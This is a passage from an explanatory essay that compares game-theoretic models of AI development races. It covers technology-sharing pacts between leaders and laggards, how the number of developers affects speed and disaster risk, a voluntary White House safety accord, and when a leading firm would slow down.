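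Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays at G. If either side breaks the agreement, the sharing ends permanently and both do what they would have done without a pact, which is often to race until one of them reaches transformative AI.

Under the pact, the leader is guaranteed first place, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both benefit from fewer accidents, because the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested. The pact also removes the danger described above, even though the gap remains, because the laggard is no longer trying to get ahead.

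### Gaps for which the pact works

When ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high, a leader and a laggard may agree only at intermediate gaps, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the gap is small, the laggard may prefer to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is large, the leader may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself because it has little to fear from a race.

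In the example, research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery 40 percent of the time. One in ten frontier discoveries leads to transformative AI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and costs the loser 4.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Would race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would stay out | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would stop sharing | Would stay out | Race |

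At that pace, two discoveries take five periods of research on average, and transformative AI is 25 periods away if only the leader works on it. A pact is therefore possible only for a fairly narrow range of gaps here, though the range is wider for some other values.

An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, so the leader gains 0.45 per period by keeping one to itself, or about 9 in total at the example's discount factor of 0.95. Winning transformative AI rather than losing it is worth 5 per period, or about 100 from the time it arrives. A moderate chance of being overtaken is therefore enough to make sharing worthwhile for the leader, but that chance shrinks as its lead grows.

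If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4, the difference falls to about 40, and the leader refuses to share at any gap. The laggard would accept a pact even at a gap of 1, since it has less to lose. A larger penalty can make a pact possible by making the leader more afraid of a race.

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A pact can also hold however large the gap is if accidents are harmful enough, because the leader then wants to prevent the laggard's accidents even when it doesn't fear losing. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no pact is possible at any gap.

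### Payment, secrecy and the nuclear precedent

A leader could offer money instead of technology, but its lead would then grow while the laggard made no progress. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this has reason to start racing shortly before it happens, which gives the leader reason to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the agreement can fail from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard able to resume the race. Payments work for some parameter values, including some for which sharing fails. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still distant.

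The pact doesn't always require each side to see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager first let the laggard do research in secret, which only an accident would expose. For some parameter values, the cost of research and the risk of an accident are enough to deter it. They then hide the leader's discoveries from the laggard and have the leader share one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The agreement then collapses because the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating.

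Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that the draft gave them nothing in return. American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see a Goldilocks effect here, because the objectors were close enough to a bomb to win concessions but not so close that they preferred to finish building one.

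The record since then is mixed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. At least one historian, Dane Swango, disputes that the United States intended the treaty to trade technology for restraint.

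The problem would be harder for an AI pact. Civilian reactors and bombs are related but distinguishable, whereas the ordinary AI discoveries in the model are steps toward the transformative one. Sharing them keeps the laggard's threat credible, but also keeps the laggard close enough to carry it out. The states would need a way to measure what they had shared. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research completed before a certain date. Their model leaves out precautions, since every period of research carries the same chance of an accident. It can show when a laggard would agree to stay out, but not whether a leader with no remaining rival would use the time to be more careful.

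## How the number of developers changes the pace and the risk

In the 2013 model, extra developers usually raise the risk by shrinking the expected lead, although they can lower it slightly when capabilities are private. In two models from 2026, all developers start level and with the same resources, so there is no lead to shrink, but extra developers still make the race faster and more dangerous because each has more to gain from speed at its rivals' expense.

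### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

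A simplified example with invented numbers, which behaves like the paper's model, shows why. Each of n identical developers spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability x. Its chance of building AGI first equals its share of total spending on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone.

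Spending on speed works like buying lottery tickets. If a developer that holds 1/n of the tickets raises x by a tiny amount ε, it adds a fraction ε/(nx) to all the tickets. It would have won anyway in 1/n of the cases where a new ticket wins, so only (n − 1)/n of those wins come from rivals, and its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Each win taken from a rival is worth 1 − x, the chance that there is a prize to collect. The harm from a disaster doesn't change this value, because a disaster is equally likely whichever developer wins and hurts everyone equally.

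The extra speed also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of races that the developer would have won anyway, and each disaster turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

(n − 1)(1 − x)/(n²x) = 2/n, so x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Developers | Share spent on speed, and disaster risk | Expected payoff of each when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
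| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

Five developers together spend 43 percent more on speed than two would with the same pool. The effect levels off, and the share of the pool spent on speed, x, never exceeds a third, because rivals can't lose more races than the extra spending wins.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar cancellation. In its model, the risk of a shared catastrophe drops out of the condition that determines when developers deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter them. In the example above, the loss from a disaster cancels only from the gain. Developers still count the danger their own speed adds, so if the loss from a disaster were 4 instead of 1, three developers would spend 12 percent on speed instead of 25.

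### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In the example, this size is three. With five developers, each expects to lose 0.14 when AGI arrives. One that quit would do worse, because the other four would still race, with a disaster risk of 27 percent, and it would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

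Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on disaster risk changes sign at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer.

At least in the example, extra resources affect the risk by shortening the wait for AGI. Developers that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, which gives them a reason to hurry, while those that expect to lose want to postpone it, which gives them a reason to slow down. A shorter wait weakens whichever reason applies. With exactly three developers, neither applies, so extra resources don't change the risk.

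Suppose developers discount the future by 5 percent a year, and each has enough resources to reach AGI in 20 years on average if it spends everything on speed. Giving each developer ten times the resources lowers the risk from 24 to 21 percent when there are two developers, but raises it from 27 to 28 percent when there are five. The effects are small, but they show why limiting computing power could raise the risk in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

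UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. If one of the two developers in the example commits to spending only 10 percent on speed, the other's best reply is 15 percent, and the disaster risk falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed developer's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, while its rival's rises to 0.38. A public project that puts safety first could influence private firms in a similar way. Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to keep up.

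Competition can speed up or delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the example, developers learn nothing from their rivals, so they don't have this reason to wait.

### What each developer demands for a month of delay

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the model, three equally advanced developers go through the decisive period of AI development, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

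A disaster caused by any developer wipes out all three developers. If none happens, each keeps a stake of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that stake. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Gan measures the value of a month as how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. This value is 8.3 percent at 50 percent research. It falls as research slows, and developers stop slowing once it no longer justifies further delay.

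Under a rule that sets the same research share for every developer, delay doesn't make any of them fall behind. A month of delay only reduces the payoff by 0.25 percent, through discounting, so the rule keeps slowing research until the benefit of another month of delay falls to 0.25 percent.

A developer that slows down alone pays the same 0.25 percent and also loses ground in the contest, which costs it another 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. It gets only a third of the reduction in hazard, because the other two developers carry on as before. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

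3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent,

which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

The table also includes two hypothetical races that each remove one of the causes. In one, every developer counts the hazard from its own research in full, as if one developer slowing down achieved as much as a common rule. In the other, arriving early doesn't help a developer win the prize.

| | Value of a month required | Research share | Length in months | Disaster risk |
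|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, own hazard counted in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

Even a research share of 0.06 percent eventually amounts to substantial compute, because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is more than the developer's entire supply at the start. The result assumes that this growth would continue through almost six years of very slow research. If the common rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best version allots 7.7 percent of compute to research and leaves a disaster risk of 47 percent.

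Two developers would spend 11 percent of their compute on research, with a disaster risk of 53 percent. Four or five would spend 95 percent, the most that the fixed safety share allows, and the risk would be 81 percent. Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total hazard that any one developer can remove by slowing down.

Unlike the firms in the fixed-pool model, Gan's developers keep all their compute when another one joins. Gan also scales the hazard so that, at a given research share, total hazard does not depend on the number of developers. The increase in risk therefore comes entirely from incentives. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

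The jump to 95 percent research is less believable than the direction of the effect. It leaves no compute for customers, which doesn't lower the developers' payoffs because the model excludes revenue from services. Real companies need that revenue and would presumably stop shifting compute to research sooner.

### How much the contest explains

A common rule lowers the disaster risk by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Gan measures how much of this reduction comes from removing the reward for arriving early and how much comes from making developers count their own hazard in full. Removing the reward first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If developers already count their own hazard in full, the risk starts at 33 percent, and removing the reward accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The reward's average share over the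 two orders is 65 percent.

The order matters because the effects of the causes multiply. In the calculation above, the factor of three applies to both the 2.5 percent from the contest and the 0.25 percent from discounting. Removing either cause therefore also removes much of the other's effect, so no single percentage describes the contest's contribution.

The contest plays a large role partly because Gan set its strength to produce the assumed racing speed. It therefore accounts for all of that speed that discounting and the shared hazard cannot explain. If real companies race for current revenue, or because they think the danger is small, the contest's strength in the model includes the effect of those motives too.

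If the disaster risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest matters less. Removing the contest achieves 69 percent of the total risk reduction when it is the first change made and 20 percent when it is the second, for an average of 44 percent. A common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, the calibration fails because a month of delay removes so little hazard that developers would go past 50 percent research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5 and 10 percent, below this limit. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but the conclusions still depend heavily on accepting a high level of danger.

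The calibration also fails for periods shorter than about 13 months, because the same risk is spread over less time. Each extra month of exposure to dangerous systems then adds more risk and offsets more of the benefit of delay. At nine months, a developer whose rivals are at 50 percent would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. If the strength of the contest stays at its original value, all three developers go to the 95 percent maximum, and the risk of disaster is 77 percent. The forecasts that Gan cites for this period have medians from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of the plausible range.

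Either of two other assumptions keeps developers from settling at 50 percent research, whatever the strength of the contest. One is that a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49 percent. The other is that more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having advanced systems in use rather than from training new ones. Under either assumption, with the contest at its original strength, developers overshoot to the 95 percent maximum.

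### Open source

Gan then supposes that every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Each discovery now advances a frontier that all the developers share, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer helps to win the prize.

The shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. When three developers share a frontier, one that reduces its research slows the whole frontier by a third as much as a common rule would. It gets a third of the reduction in hazard and a third of the delay, so it makes the same trade-off as the common rule. The developers slow to an average research share of 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest were removed and the frontiers stayed separate.

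Developers that are always exactly level under complete openness are therefore as careful as a common rule would make them. In the 2013 model, two developers that know they are level take no precautions at all, because a developer in that model can pull ahead by cutting precautions, which it cannot do under complete openness.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. At the contest strength in the model, a three-month delay improves its odds against each rival by about 25 percent.
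- **Private research.** Findings that a developer keeps to itself can still put it ahead, so it has a reason to speed up again.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach developers in other countries, which the model leaves out.

The model treats disaster as a loss of control over AI and omits misuse by outsiders who obtain the published findings, so the case for openness is weaker than the result alone implies. Publishing how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect as publishing capability findings, because a developer could still keep those findings private and pull ahead.

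### One developer's restraint

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The disaster risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Similarly, if only one developer limits its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

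By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer, at 0.06 percent, would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of disaster, while each rival's would roughly double. Under the common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would therefore fail in the model, even though every developer would be better off if all of them kept it.

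When one developer slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. Its restraint improves their odds of winning the prize, which gives them more to lose in a disaster. But it can also make another month of head start shift their odds by more, which encourages them to go faster. Gan finds that, in a race among N developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the stake that each developer keeps anyway. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the stake. The baseline is exactly on that boundary, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times the stake. The claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will respond to a credible commitment by slowing down is therefore less secure when there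 are many developers and the prize is modest.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

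The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own research share and gains as much from speed as before.

The accord could still make the race safer if its audits led companies to do more safety research. If all three developers in the model used 25 percent of their compute for safety instead of 5 percent, the disaster risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is a slightly larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping its capability research. But the developers would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they used 25 percent of their compute for safety and also followed a common rule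 on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Audits might instead make existing safety research more productive. If it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent as long as developers kept their research at 50 percent. But they would respond by raising their research to 61 percent, and the risk would be 66 percent.

These figures show what more safety research could achieve, but the accord does not require any particular amount of it. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits would work. The accord allows for later laws based on its controls. Such laws would make the controls binding but would still let each company choose its speed.

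A shared rule on speed would have to comply with competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to limit their research. Gan would treat such an agreement differently from one on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The rule would also need enforcement, because it keeps the companies level and any one of them could still improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly speeding up.

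## When a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up

A speed rule that applied to every company would keep evenly matched companies even, but a leader that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. In November 2026, Amodei followed his September call for a slowdown with a second essay, which disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

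In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. When the danger of running ahead of safety is in a middle range, the leader slows down if its lead is small and races if its lead is large. This is the opposite of the 2013 rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity.

### Profit, safety and hazard

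At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1. A hazard appears only when the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, passes the safety threshold. Going further past it never lowers the hazard. The threshold advances at a constant speed g that the firms cannot change.

Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability).

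The rate α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate r. They ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took this harm into account.

One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The firms' profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both race, and at half that rate if both pace, moving along the threshold at speed 1/2.

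The hazard in this example is proportional to the distance above the threshold. Two racing firms move away from the threshold at a speed of 0.5, and the hazard reaches 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time. It keeps rising after that, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting on the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard, and in this example it equals 0.9.

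When two firms are level and on the threshold, the value of pacing or racing per unit of current profit is one divided by the rate at which future profits lose value. If both firms pace forever, this rate is the discount rate minus the growth rate, 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so pacing is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4. If both race forever, growth rises to 1 but the hazard adds 0.9 to the rate, which becomes 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, so racing is worth 0.345.

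### The two cutoffs

The paper's main theorem is about two patterns of behavior. In the racing pattern, both firms always race. In the pacing pattern, a laggard races until it catches up, and the leader responds in whatever way is most profitable. When the firms are level, they pace along the threshold. If they start above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting would not be worthwhile.

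| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing pattern | Pacing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Both cutoffs come from weighing lost profit growth against avoided hazard. A firm that slows down alone, from full speed to g, loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress was reducing the firm's profits, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). In each case, slowing down is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is larger than the loss.

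Below the lower cutoff, two firms that are level would rather race than pace, even if they could trust each other completely. By racing, either firm can get at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does, so neither will accept pacing forever. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, so the racing pattern no longer holds.

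Between the cutoffs, two firms tied at the threshold could both pace and face no danger, or both race until a disaster ends their profits. Both firms prefer the outcome where both pace, but racing is still the best response to a rival that always races.

In the example, the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to a speed of 0.5, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the laggard paces once it is level, slowing down is worth 0.3699 by the paper's formulas. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if the laggard keeps racing and raises it by 7 percent if the laggard paces.

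The theorem does not determine which pattern firms will follow in the middle range. Firms that start level can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm then gains by stopping, provided joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. They prove this for hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, because racing forever is then a credible threat.

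### Why a larger lead makes slowing down less attractive

Suppose a leader on the threshold starts pacing with a lead of G, and the laggard races until it catches up and then paces too. The lead lasts for G/(1 − g) units of time. Until it is gone, the leader's future profits lose value at the rate

a = r + β − αg,

which adds the laggard's progress to the discount rate and subtracts the leader's own growth. If this phase lasted forever, it would be worth 1/a. Joint pacing is worth the larger amount P, but it begins only when the firms are level. The slowdown as a whole is therefore worth

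1/a + (P − 1/a) × exp(−aG/(1 − g)).

In the example, this is 0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6G), which falls as the lead grows. Racing is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's profit at any lead, because two racing firms advance equally and the lead never changes.

The table uses these formulas with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The last column shows how far above the threshold a leader can start and still prefer to stop and wait for safety.

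| Lead | Time until the laggard is level | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Farthest above safety at which the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Never waits |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Never waits |

The leader paces if its lead is below about 0.29 and races if its lead is larger. With a constant hazard, it has no reason to race first and slow down later, because it gains most from letting the laggard catch up if it starts immediately. With the rising hazard in the paper's example, racing from the threshold is also worth 0.345, so a leader more than 0.29 ahead would not start pacing there either.

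The growth and hazard rates explain the pattern. While the leader paces alone, it gives up 1.0 in profit growth to avoid a hazard of 0.9. Once the laggard has caught up and paces too, it gives up only 0.5 to avoid the same hazard. Slowing down is therefore a net loss until the lead is gone, and a larger lead means the leader must wait longer for the gain.

A leader with a larger lead earns more, so it would lose more in a disaster. But in this model, its gain from each further step in capability rises in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

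A leader with a larger lead also needs to be more confident that the laggard will pace after catching up. At a lead of 0.1, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of this is at least 17 percent. At a lead of 0.2, the chance has to be at least 48 percent, and above 0.29 slowing down is not worthwhile even if the laggard is certain to pace.

The limit of 0.29 comes from applying the paper's formulas to one set of values, but Fudenberg and Koh prove in their appendix that, throughout the model, widening the lead never turns a leader that would race into one that would slow down. In their diagram of the leader's choices when safety advances at 0.9, a larger lead narrows the range of distances above the threshold over which the leader pauses, as in the last column of the table. The diagram cannot confirm a limit like 0.29, because it uses an effective hazard of 0.2018, and a leader on the threshold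 paces at every lead when the hazard is above that case's upper cutoff of 0.2.

### When the lead stops mattering

Above the upper cutoff, pacing is worthwhile for a leader on the threshold even without the laggard's cooperation. In the main example, at a constant hazard of 1.1, racing is worth 0.323. Pacing is worth at least 1/a, or 0.333, even if the laggard is so far behind that it never catches up, so the leader paces whatever its lead. The lead still matters if the leader starts above the threshold, because it must then pause completely and remains exposed to the hazard while it waits.

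The limit on the lead rises steeply as the hazard approaches the upper cutoff. It is 0.04 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.17 at 0.8 and 0.68 at 0.99. The limit also rises with patience. If the discount rate in the example were 2 instead of 3, a leader facing a hazard of 0.9 would pace at leads up to 0.46, because it would give more weight to the return from joint pacing.

Faster progress on safety can remove the limit. At a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.9, and the leader then paces at any lead. When the threshold moves faster, a firm gives up less growth by keeping to it. So besides making a given capability less dangerous, safety research makes a leader more willing to wait for it.

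Faster safety does not always end racing, however. When the hazard starts from zero and rises with distance, two racing firms that are only slightly faster than safety take a long time to reach danger. With the example's values for α, β and r, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance, however close g comes to full speed. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1, and firms race only if the jump is tiny. How much danger the first small step beyond safety brings is therefore important for policy, but it can't be determined from the model.

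### Why the 2013 rule points the other way

In the 2013 model, the leader needs only enough of a lead to win, so it can give up the rest for safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and the leader profits from its whole lead for as long as it lasts, so it has none to spare. If the leader slows down, it also loses its lead before the laggard does anything in return.

Roussel and colleagues keep the finish line, and their leader behaves as in the 2013 model even when it expects the laggard to race. The table compares their model with Fudenberg and Koh's. The middle column shows how harmful a disaster must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for Roussel and colleagues' leader to pause while its rival races. These figures assume that the winner takes everything and luck matters little. The last column shows the constant hazard at which the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's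 example paces.

| Lead | Harm needed (Roussel and colleagues) | Hazard needed (Fudenberg and Koh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | Any | 0.90 |

The leads are in different units, so only the directions of their effects are comparable. In the middle column, a leader with a larger lead loses little by pausing, because it will probably still win. In the last column, a larger lead makes pacing less attractive, because the leader has to give up more of that lead before the laggard slows down.

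Real AI companies have features of both models. They earn revenue from customers now, and a firm that falls behind loses some of it. Many also expect a decisive stage, after which being first might matter far more than current revenue. The 2013 model better describes a leader the more weight that leader gives to this stage, while Fudenberg and Koh's model better describes a leader that mainly wants to protect its market position.

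### If the laggard slows down before it is level

The effect of the lead depends on the laggard racing until it catches up, which it has good reasons to do. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a firm behind it can advance and raise its profits without adding danger. If the laggard advanced slowly, the leader would have to wait longer for joint pacing and would be less willing to slow down.

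Suppose instead that both firms slow to a speed of 0.5 at the same time and the gap stays the same. Joint pacing is then worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its own current profit, at any lead, compared with 0.345 for racing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the threat to race forever after any departure would also sustain joint pacing, by the same reasoning that Fudenberg and Koh use for level firms. Each firm must see immediately what the other does, since delays make pacing harder to sustain.

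A laggard that is close behind would not want an agreement to preserve the current gap. If it is 0.1 behind, the leader will let it catch up, which is worth 0.469 to the laggard. But if it is 0.5 behind, the leader will race and the laggard gets only 0.345, so it does better by accepting the gap. This suggests that such an agreement has the best prospects when the gap is large, which is also when the leader is least likely to slow down on its own.

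Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms can do better by taking turns than by pacing from a level start. One firm races while the other pauses, then they switch, so the lead passes back and forth. Each firm accepts falling behind because its own turn will come, and if either breaks the pattern, both race permanently. This works when the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and when a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard. It does not work in the main example, where α is 2 and the discount rate and hazard add up to 3.9. Taking turns also exposes the firms to dangers that pacing would avoid, so it may not be good for others even when it suits both firms.

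### How fast a lead disappears

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can move as fast as the leader but learns nothing from it, so a leader that slows down loses its lead at a steady rate. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

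If the leader halts, with the follower's own research advancing at a constant speed w and diffusion closing a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/w.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the baseline, where research speeds up over time, Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. This lag and catch-up time imply that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, but nobody has measured this share.

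A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. It keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, which in the baseline is 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Because computing power keeps growing, the leader can do this with 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts 0.5 percent into capability research and 25 percent into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

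These results are reassuring for a leader that only wants to stay in front, but less so for one whose profits depend on the size of its lead, because diffusion is fastest at the start of a pause. In the version with constant research speeds, a leader that is six months ahead and could halt for 12 months before the follower catches up would lose about two thirds of its lead in the first six months. A smaller lead also leaves less time for a later pause, even if the follower never overtakes.

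Gan also counts the follower as a source of danger, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* two firms at the frontier are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's baseline, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27 percent. A leader acting alone can therefore get most of the benefit of a one-year pause. For a longer pause, the follower has to pause too, because it would otherwise overtake the leader. If both pause for 24 months, the probability falls to 7 percent.

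These figures hold only if the first country to finish development ends the danger from both countries, for example by intervening against the other's systems. If the follower instead continues development alone until it finishes, the risk with the 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

### How much weight the reversal can bear

Fudenberg and Koh's result depends largely on their exponential profit formula, under which a leader never runs out of profitable improvements, however capable its AI becomes. If further progress eventually added little to profits, a firm far ahead would give up less by slowing down, and a larger lead might again make it more careful. Fudenberg and Koh allow for other profit formulas when they study threats between evenly matched firms, but not when they derive the leader's response to a gap.

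The numbers in the example also do not represent months or real risks. The model requires firms to discount the future faster than their profits grow when both race. If a firm discounted at 10 percent a year, one unit of time in the example would be 30 years. The hazard of 0.9 would then be 3 percent a year, and a lead of 0.29 would be nearly nine years of racing. Profits would grow by only about 3 percent a year in a race, far more slowly than firms in a booming AI industry would expect.

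The speed of safety progress is also fixed, so a leader that slows down gains time but cannot use its lead to make safety advance faster. A firm that moved researchers and chips from capabilities to safety would raise g, which lowers both cutoffs. If a leader with more resources could raise g by more, a large lead would have a benefit that the model omits.

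## What happens when a rival's choices are seen late or not trusted

Firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if each finds out soon enough when the other speeds up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far a race goes when firms see each other's decisions immediately. They then ask how much further it goes when firms see those decisions late, or when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop.

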